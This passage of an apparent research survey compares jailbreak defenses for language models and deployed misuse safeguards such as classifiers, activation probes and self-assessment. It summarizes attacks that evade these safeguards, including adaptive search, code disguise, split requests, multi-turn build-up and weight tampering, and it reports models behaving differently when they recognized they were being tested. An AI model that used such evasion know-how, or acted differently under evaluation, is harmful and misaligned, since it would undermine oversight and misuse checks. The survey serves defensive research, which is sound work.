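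| Defense | Harm, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless requests refused | Harm, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 10.9% | 63.2 | 9.1% |
| Refusal training | 15.7 | 23.9% | 25.7 | 33.9% |
| DPO | 6.7 | 48.8% | 32.4 | 16.5% |
| Representation rerouting | 12.0 | 11.3% | 50.9 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8% | 1.9 | 100.0% |
| CAST | 35.5 | 28.3% | 58.9 | 12.6% |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5% | 13.3 | 2.6% |
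| HARC followed by DPO | 1.5 | 10.0% | 26.0 | 5.7% |

HARC does not have the lowest harm score on either model, but the defenses that score lower than HARC alone refuse far more harmless requests. Its margin over representation rerouting is small on Llama and large on Qwen, where the researchers tried several settings for rerouting but none worked well. Adding DPO helped on Llama but hurt on Qwen. The comparison omits ReFAT and LAT, so it does not show whether coupling two signals is better than training against the loss of one.

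The researchers isolated the effect of the coupling. On three of the attacks, training with only the refusal and preservation terms gave an average harm score of 23.3 on Llama and 40.0 on Qwen. Adding the full coupling loss lowered these to 12.0 and 17.3. But coupling at the prompt alone did just as well on Llama (12.0) and better on Qwen (14.7), so the half of the loss motivated by the discovery that harm reappears in the answer did not clearly make the model more robust. The full version did refuse somewhat fewer harmless requests. As with ReFAT, there is no control with random directions.

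The code disguise remained the hardest attack. Training lowered its harm score from 35.0 to 29.0 on Llama and from 41.7 to 34.0 on Qwen. The disguise leaves both signals weak in the prompt, so the defense has little to amplify. The paper attributes the small improvement to a loss gradient that nearly vanishes when an activation is at right angles to both directions. But the gradient of a cosine has length sin θ/‖h‖, where θ is the angle between the activation h and the direction, so it is greatest at a right angle. A simpler explanation is that the training set contained ordinary harmful requests and none disguised as code. Model size seems to help, because on Llama 3.1 70B the score for this attack fell from 68.8 to 24.2, and the other three attacks scored below 1.

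HARC changes only a small part of the model's activations. This may be why it does so little damage to general ability, but it also makes HARC easy to undo. Someone with access to the weights could reverse it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples, no more than it took to reverse ordinary refusal training. Reversing representation rerouting took about 400. Fine-tuning for a specialized field can also weaken a model's refusals, even when no one intends it to. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing such models by writing the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned weights, the reverse of the edit that Arditi and colleagues used to remove it.

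## How the defenses fare against attackers who adapt

Most of the attack success rates given so far come from each defense's own developers, who tested it against existing attacks they chose. A low rate means that those attacks usually failed, but an attacker who knows how the defense works can look for one that succeeds.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness

Even without a new attack, the average success rate of existing attacks can hide much of the risk. *MixAT* (2025), a defense paper, tested the LAT version of Llama 3 8B that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. The test used 40 harmful requests, each in plain form and under six attacks. The seven success rates ranged from 0% to 25% and averaged 11%. But different attacks worked on different requests, so 40% of the requests got a harmful answer at least once.

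Repeated attempts add up in the same way. If each attempt works with probability α, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts works is

1 − (1 − α)ᴺ

With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, that is 63%.

An adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried this on 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero reported attack success rates. Adaptive attacks worked more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Several of these defenses target prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. One of them let through 2% of attacks on a standard test set but 96% of adaptive ones. Against representation rerouting, the adaptive attack worked on 100% of HarmBench's requests.

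Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to test whether each defense would break, not how much effort it would take. Rerouting may therefore still stop a casual attacker. They also warn that their figures for different defenses may not be comparable. A failed automated attack is also weak evidence that a defense is secure. On a subset of their tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time.

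Nasr and colleagues group rerouting with defenses that train on a fixed collection of attacks, but this describes it poorly, since Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers, not attack prompts. Nasr and colleagues' more general point comes from image recognition, where adversarial training worked only when it searched for new perturbations as the model changed, and even then it protected only against the kind of attack it searched for. *MixAT* has some evidence that this holds for language models too. Preparing all the training attacks in advance raised the share of requests on which at least one attack worked from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. LAT searches during training, so by this argument it should hold up better than rerouting, but Nasr and colleagues did not test it.

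### The retest of rerouting

Schwinn and Geisler made the first serious challenge to rerouting within weeks of its publication. Zou and colleagues had reported that attacks on the vectors representing the input tokens worked on only 15.7% of requests to their rerouted Mistral model and 9.6% to their rerouted Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler suspected that these rates were low because the attack was weak. Such attacks can change the vectors without limit, and in other fields unlimited attacks of this kind should always succeed.

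They kept the original models, evaluation script and judge, and improved the search without tuning it. The success rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7%, and both reached 100% when they also judged several answers per request instead of one. This last step changed the attack, but 9.6% and 100% are also not strictly comparable because one harmful answer among several now counts as a success. That measure is reasonable for an attacker who can try again. A manual check found that the judge made few errors, and more of them were missed successes than false ones.

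The attack requires access to the model's weights, because it feeds the model vectors that need not correspond to any words. Someone who has downloaded an open model can do this, but a customer of a proprietary model cannot. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for the proprietary case and recommend it mainly as a sanity check on claims of robustness. It also reached 100% success on three models without rerouting, so it does not show that rerouting is weaker than other defenses. It did not overturn the original results for attacks made of words, although Schwinn and Geisler mention that other testers were already getting past rerouting with handwritten prompts.

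Schwinn and Geisler thank Zou and colleagues for releasing their code and models and for helping with the retest. Schwinn co-developed a rival defense, embedding-space adversarial training, and so has an interest in the outcome.

### Rerouting and LAT under the same attacks

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), an attack paper, tested six attacks on four versions of Llama 3 8B. One version was trained with MixAT, which perturbs the input vectors of reworded harmful requests. The table gives success rates for five of the attacks.

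| Attack | Original | LAT | Rerouting | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 70% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Role-play template evolved by search (AutoDAN) | 59% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Rewriting by an attacker model (PAIR) | 25% | 14% | 7% | 1% |
| Many random variations of the request | 100% | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Prompts from a diffusion language model | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Rerouting did better than LAT against suffixes and PAIR but far worse against random variations. The paper's own attack, in the last row, defeated every version most of the time, even though the researchers did not optimize its prompts for any of the four models.

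MixAT resisted best, but it also made Llama 3 refuse many harmless requests that look harmful. In its developers' own tests, the MixAT model complied with only 40% of these requests, compared with 64% for the released LAT model and 98% for the original model.

A released model can also be more robust than its method usually produces. MixAT's developers retrained LAT with the public code and reported that they could not reproduce the released model's robustness. At least one attack worked on 67.5% of the requests against their version, compared with 40% for the released model and 90% for the undefended one. But their version complied with 84% of the harmless requests, so the gap may just reflect a different balance between safety and usefulness.

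Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, also let the attacker alter a model's activations or weights. Some of them helped develop LAT, so they are not fully independent of it. Eight of their nine versions of Llama 3 8B had safety training, including a rerouted one and a LAT-trained one, and they jailbroke all eight. Fine-tuning and a proprietary multi-turn attack worked best.

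They also trained several defenses on the same data to make models unlearn hazardous biology. The table shows each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject, where guessing gives 25%.

| Llama 3 8B | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |

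Prompt attacks recovered almost none of the accuracy that rerouting had removed, but tampering recovered about nine-tenths of it. This fits the earlier evidence that rerouting blocks access to knowledge without erasing it. Adding LAT to RMU did not help here. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards for open-weight models, added LAT to rerouting and found similar performance overall, with somewhat better resistance to certain prompt attacks.

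Tampering may also indicate how vulnerable a model is to prompts that nobody has found yet. On 64 of 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning restored at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. With secret attacks supplied by the UK's AI Security Institute, this held for 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues suggest that developers use tampering tests as a cautious estimate of the worst case. Most of the 65 were snapshots from eight training methods applied to one base model, so the pattern needs checking with other methods and base models.

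*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, including Schwinn, 2026) explains why adversarially trained models still fail on requests that someone has merely translated or put into the past tense. The min–max formula of Mądry and colleagues should ideally average over every request a model might meet, but in practice it averages over the few hundred or few thousand that the developers collected. The inner search finds the worst perturbation near each of those, but a reworded request may lie far from all of them.

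Their remedy is to train on 1,600 varied prompts written by a diffusion language model and to perturb the input vectors as well. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. However, one of their test attacks comes from the same generator as the training prompts, so an advantage against that attack is expected.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Rerouting has a more specific weakness to multi-turn attacks, which build on the model's own replies. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) automated one such attack against Llama 3 8B and its rerouted version, with 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. It succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the rerouted one. In the original tests of rerouting, which used only single-prompt attacks, the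 average success rate was 3.8%. The multi-turn rates are approximate because the automated judge's ratings sometimes differed from the researchers' own.

To find out why, they carried out five successful attacks on the rerouted model by hand and studied the final harmful answer in each. They trained a probe to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, using the single-turn examples Zou and colleagues had used for rerouting. On unseen single-turn examples, the probe classified 99.9% of tokens correctly in the rerouted model and 99.7% in the original. They then gave each model the same final answer with varying amounts of the preceding conversation, and counted how many of the answer's tokens the probe classified as harmful.

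The share generally fell as Bullwinkel and colleagues included more of the conversation, often sharply with the first added turn. With the whole conversation included, both models represented the answer as more benign than harmful. The share rose again when the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing. They conclude that no single turn contains enough explicit harm to move the model out of a "benign" region, so neither refusal nor rerouting takes effect.

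The rerouting loss holds activations in place on text similar to the retained set, so it should leave an answer unchanged if its activations resemble those from that set.

Putting the whole conversation into a single user message barely changed the probe results, and the attack generally still worked. The attack therefore depends on the accumulated context rather than the division into turns. Hiding the model's earlier replies from its attention raised the harmful share in some conversations but made little difference in others, where the user's messages seemed to matter more.

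The diagnosis is tentative. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be reacting to some other difference between long conversations and the short examples it was trained on. They could have checked this by placing an unrelated, harmless conversation before the same answers. They also examined only successful attacks, so they cannot say whether failed ones look different inside the model. And they did not change the activations to see whether restoring the harm signal would restore a refusal, so their study is not a mechanistic analysis in the sense used here.

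As a remedy, they propose building defenses that also target harmful representations in multi-turn conversations, but they did not test this. They cite other groups' modified versions of the rerouting loss, one of them aimed at multi-turn attacks, but did not test these either.

### An argument that some weakness will remain

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, argue that there is a structural reason to expect some weakness to remain even if better defenses close each of these gaps. They treat a jailbreak as a gradual change to the input vectors that moves a model from refusing a request to answering it, while the model still represents the request as harmful.

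In a simple version of their argument, s measures how strongly the model leans toward answering. Its gradient, ∇s, is the direction of change to the input that raises s fastest. Suppose that only changes within a certain set of directions, U, affect how harmful the request seems to the model. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of the gradient after removing the part in U:

R = ∇s − P(∇s)

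where P projects a vector onto U. If ∇s = (3, 4) and only the first coordinate affects perceived harm, then R = (0, 4). A small move along the second coordinate makes the model more willing to answer without making the request seem less harmful. If R were zero everywhere, small changes could make the model more willing to answer only by making the request seem less harmful.

Chen and colleagues show that R is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Some come from normalization (the rescaling of activations between steps) and from the way the residual stream adds outputs together. Another comes from any mismatch at the end of the network between what controls refusal and what represents harm. Training can't adjust these contributions directly, so the attention heads and MLPs would have to cancel them while still producing helpful answers to harmless requests.

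The claimed trade-off between safety and usefulness follows from a property of real-analytic functions, which a power series can describe around every point. If two such functions agree on any small open region, they agree everywhere on the connected region around it. So if eliminating R requires the attention heads and MLPs to compute one function on harmful inputs, and usefulness requires a different one on harmless inputs, they cannot do both exactly.

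The theorem rules out only meeting both requirements exactly. The sigmoid function is real-analytic, yet it is within 0.001 of 0 for every input below −7 and within 0.001 of 1 for every input above 7. A model could likewise come very close to meeting both requirements, and the theorem sets no minimum tradeoff for doing so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reducing R below some threshold may be enough in practice. They also do not prove that the two required functions differ in any actual model.

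Their argument is also limited to small changes to continuous vectors, which may not correspond to any text an attacker could type. It assumes that the model keeps recognizing the harm, so it doesn't cover attacks that hide that harm. The code disguise the HARC researchers tested would be one example, and gradual conversations may be another.

Chen and colleagues also tested five attack methods on five models, and report that R accounted for nearly all of the local shift from refusing to answering. Their method partly guarantees this result. They represented perceived harm by a single direction, taken from the plain request before adding any tokens, so any effect that works through the added tokens counts as escape. They did not test whether suppressing R makes jailbreaks less successful, which they list as future work.

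### Whether analysis makes a defense harder to break

No fair comparison exists yet between defenses built on an analysis of jailbreaks and other defenses. Outsiders have tested rerouting and LAT the most, but these came from general work on hidden states and from adversarial training, not from analyses of jailbreaks. None of the independent tests described in this section includes ReFAT, the clearest product of a jailbreak analysis, which is hard to include because it has no official code. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test their suffix mitigation against adaptive attacks.

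The nearest substitute is Coalson and Hong's comparison, in which LAT did almost as well as their own method. Their attack on DeepRefusal used a direction found by gradient search. It also shows that a defense based on one identified mechanism can leave an attacker free to use another.

A fair test would train each defense on the same model and data, match their refusal rates on harmless requests, and give attackers equal time to adapt to each. It should also include conversations that build gradually to a harmful request. If the harm signal fades over such a conversation, Zhao and colleagues' analysis-based monitor, Latent Guard, should miss the final request, but they did not test it on conversations.

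## Safeguards on deployed models and their debt to this research

The defenses compared so far mostly change the model itself. A developer that serves a model through its own product can also run separate safeguards that check each conversation and block or report the harmful ones. Developers have published detection rates, false alarm rates and costs for several of these safeguards, and sometimes name the research they are based on.

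### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic described the first version of its main safeguard in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for instance, but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. The researchers used the rules to generate synthetic training data for two classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the answer as the model writes it.

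According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first-generation classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries. Participants in a bug bounty program found one universal jailbreak.

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't read the prompt. These tricks make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%. Another cut it only to 49%, so attackers may find disguises that weaken the model less.

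Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Because the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair, they added a first classifier that needs less compute, screens all traffic, and passes on only the tenth it flags as suspicious. In the final system, this first classifier is a linear probe on the guarded model's activations.

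### A probe as the first filter

Like the linear probe that Kirch and colleagues trained, this probe computes a weighted sum of activations, but it uses all the model's layers at once and scores every token. Each training conversation has a single label, even though a harmful conversation usually begins with harmless text. If training penalized low scores on every token of a harmful conversation, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings.

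Cunningham and colleagues solved this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens, which smooths out isolated spikes, and weighting the error at each position t by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_t′ / τ)

Here z̄_t is the smoothed score, the sum runs over all positions t′, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly high scores dominate. If three positions score −3, −3 and 2, the position scoring 2 receives 98.7% of the weight. The probe therefore needs only one high score in a harmful conversation, but a single confident false alarm in a harmless one incurs a large penalty.

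The probe let through roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. That was better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as good as the larger one, though the probe flagged more harmless science questions. It takes almost no compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a similar probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

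The probe also made different mistakes from the text classifiers, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier and combines the two scores as

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

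| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% as much computing as serving Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with the three or four expected at the first system's rate, which is encouraging but could be luck. The tests also differed in the models guarded and in some of the questions and rewards. Still, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the complete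 system, a much harder test than replaying old jailbreaks, and none found a universal one.

Anthropic's reported 87% drop compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the original paper, but the version of the older system in the table refused 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes all refused queries, even any that were harmful.

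### Long prompts at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published comparable work on requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes check only the user's prompt, which can be up to about a million tokens long.

A probe that averages its scores over a long prompt can easily miss a short attack. Suppose ten consecutive harmful tokens score 5 each and 990 harmless ones score −1. The average is −0.94, which looks safe. Taking the highest single score finds the attack, but then any token in a long harmless prompt can cause a false alarm. One probe that relied on its highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of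 these averages, which is 5 in the example.

They compared it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
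| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Existing jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Its error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a weighted average that heavily penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic. Sending Flash only the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about gave a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

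The last row of the table shows how far some results can exceed a low average. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they do not claim that these are identical to the probes they tested.

A newer probe monitors the model's answer as well as the prompt. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built it for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from their company, Reflection AI. It uses a small recurrent network that updates its state at every token, so the score reflects earlier messages. They trained it on over a million labeled pieces of conversation, each covering a single request or action, so the score can fall when the model refuses and rise again if the model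 later starts to help.

At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. With an extra processor for the probe, Beam produced 0.6% less text per second. In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but attackers in a replay cannot change tactics when the probe catches them.

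### What a probe owes to interpretability

A developer can train such a probe with access to a model's activations and labeled examples, without knowing why any jailbreak works. The suffix mitigation and ReFAT, by contrast, each act on something that researchers had already found attacks to affect. Latent Guard is in between because it classifies activations but reads them at a token chosen through analysis.

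The production probes involve no comparable choice. Cunningham and colleagues used every layer because using fewer let more attacks through. Kramár and colleagues chose among designs by their error rates. They also used AlphaEvolve, an automated system for improving programs, to search for new designs. Such a search requires only a score to improve, not a theory of jailbreaks, and this one found a probe about as accurate as their own.

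Anthropic says that its probes build on its interpretability research, which is reasonable as a description of the general technique. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on linear probes from 2016, before chat models existed, and the representation engineering paper by Zou and colleagues. For one of their baseline designs, Kramár and colleagues cite the circuit breaker paper, which compared probes with rerouting. Both papers therefore draw on general methods for reading hidden states, and neither derives its probe from an analysis of how a particular jailbreak works.

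Interpretability researchers have also tried to find better inputs for classifiers. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained detectors for bioweapons content on interpretable features instead of raw activations. The features helped in a few situations, but raw activations were a strong baseline and much simpler to use.

Analyses of jailbreaks may still help predict where a probe will fail. Several of the studies described earlier found jailbreaks that weaken the internal signal of harm, although Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. Kirch and colleagues' probes also often failed on types of attack absent from their training data. Both kinds of attack are an obvious test for any probe.

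### Asking the model after it has answered

Anthropic's newest published safeguard, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), has Claude judge each conversation immediately after replying, without a probe. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model's intermediate results for the conversation are still in memory.

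On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes.

A 1% false-positive rate is also far too high for automatic blocking. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were harmful, self-assessment would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 999 others, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The flags can still help in deciding which accounts to look at more closely.

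The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) summarizes further results in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026). Self-assessment adds less than 2% to computing costs. Among four models of different sizes, the share of violations detected at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Leaving cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data barely reduced detection of those harms. But when self-assessment was used as a live filter, it lowered attack success only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what had triggered a block and try again. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background and groups the flags by customer each night.

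Self-assessment builds on earlier research in which language models monitor their own behavior, and it doesn't require analyzing a jailbreak. It is consistent with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. A jailbreak that hides the harm is harder to catch, because the disguise is still in the conversation when the model judges it. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has nevertheless revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

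### Detection with single neurons

All these systems depend on training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual neurons in open-weight models could detect harmful text without such training. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons, based on the passages that most activated each neuron and what it contributed to the output.

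The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, so they might be most useful against new kinds of misuse that have no labeled examples yet. Shone and Dunlap also argue that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, which challenges one reason for training the feature dictionaries used in attribution graphs.

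This method depends more on interpretation than a probe does, because someone has to work out what a neuron responds to. But a neuron that responds to harmful text may play no part in a jailbreak, so this method also detects harmful text without relying on a known jailbreak mechanism.

### What developers do not disclose

There is too little public information about some deployed safeguards to establish their origin. Anthropic redacted proprietary details and anything that might help an attacker from its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Anthropic describes the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous uses, a description that could fit text classifiers, probes or both.

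OpenAI also filters in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject, such as biology, and a second one, which uses more compute, then examines the conversations that do. They describe the system briefly and don't report its detection rate, false-positive rate or compute use. They also don't say whether either stage reads activations, so their account doesn't show whether OpenAI drew on interpretability research.

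*Constitutional Classifiers++* also leaves open whether Anthropic uses representation rerouting, LAT, or anything like them to train Claude. It lists the two methods among related work, but describes only the safeguards around Claude, not how Anthropic trained Claude to refuse.

Safeguards can also perform differently in use than in published tests. Anthropic reported that a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons detected 94.8% of them with no false positives, but this was a preliminary test on synthetic data. When Claude Fable 5 came out, the question "What is protein?" triggered its filters, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The question soon received a normal answer.

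A safeguard may fail because it is not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people could access. A setting intended for internal use had disabled the blocking and the logging.

### How interpretability teams judge the practical value of their work

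Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend working on tasks with measurable results and trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering and probes. Five of the seven people who wrote the Gemini probe paper also co-wrote this post, so the team's contribution to that safeguard included people experienced in working with activations.

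Nanda and colleagues base part of their argument on a failed prediction. They had expected probes built on the interpretable features of sparse autoencoders to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but found this largely false. They credit interpretability with real successes, but say these came from very incomplete understanding. In one such success, Anthropic researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in alignment tests partly because it recognized that it was being tested. When they subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8% of cases.

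Nanda and colleagues concede that more ambitious research might succeed with more time, and they do not argue that it should stop. One commenter on the post objected to choosing research by its expected impact, arguing that nobody could have foreseen what Newton's or Darwin's discoveries would make possible. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps.

Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey says one reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads activations instead. One copy of a model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation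 from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested.

The update mainly concerns models that misbehave on their own, not users who jailbreak them. But a monitor that describes activations in words could also help explain a jailbreak, for instance by showing whether the model represented the request as harmful before it answered.
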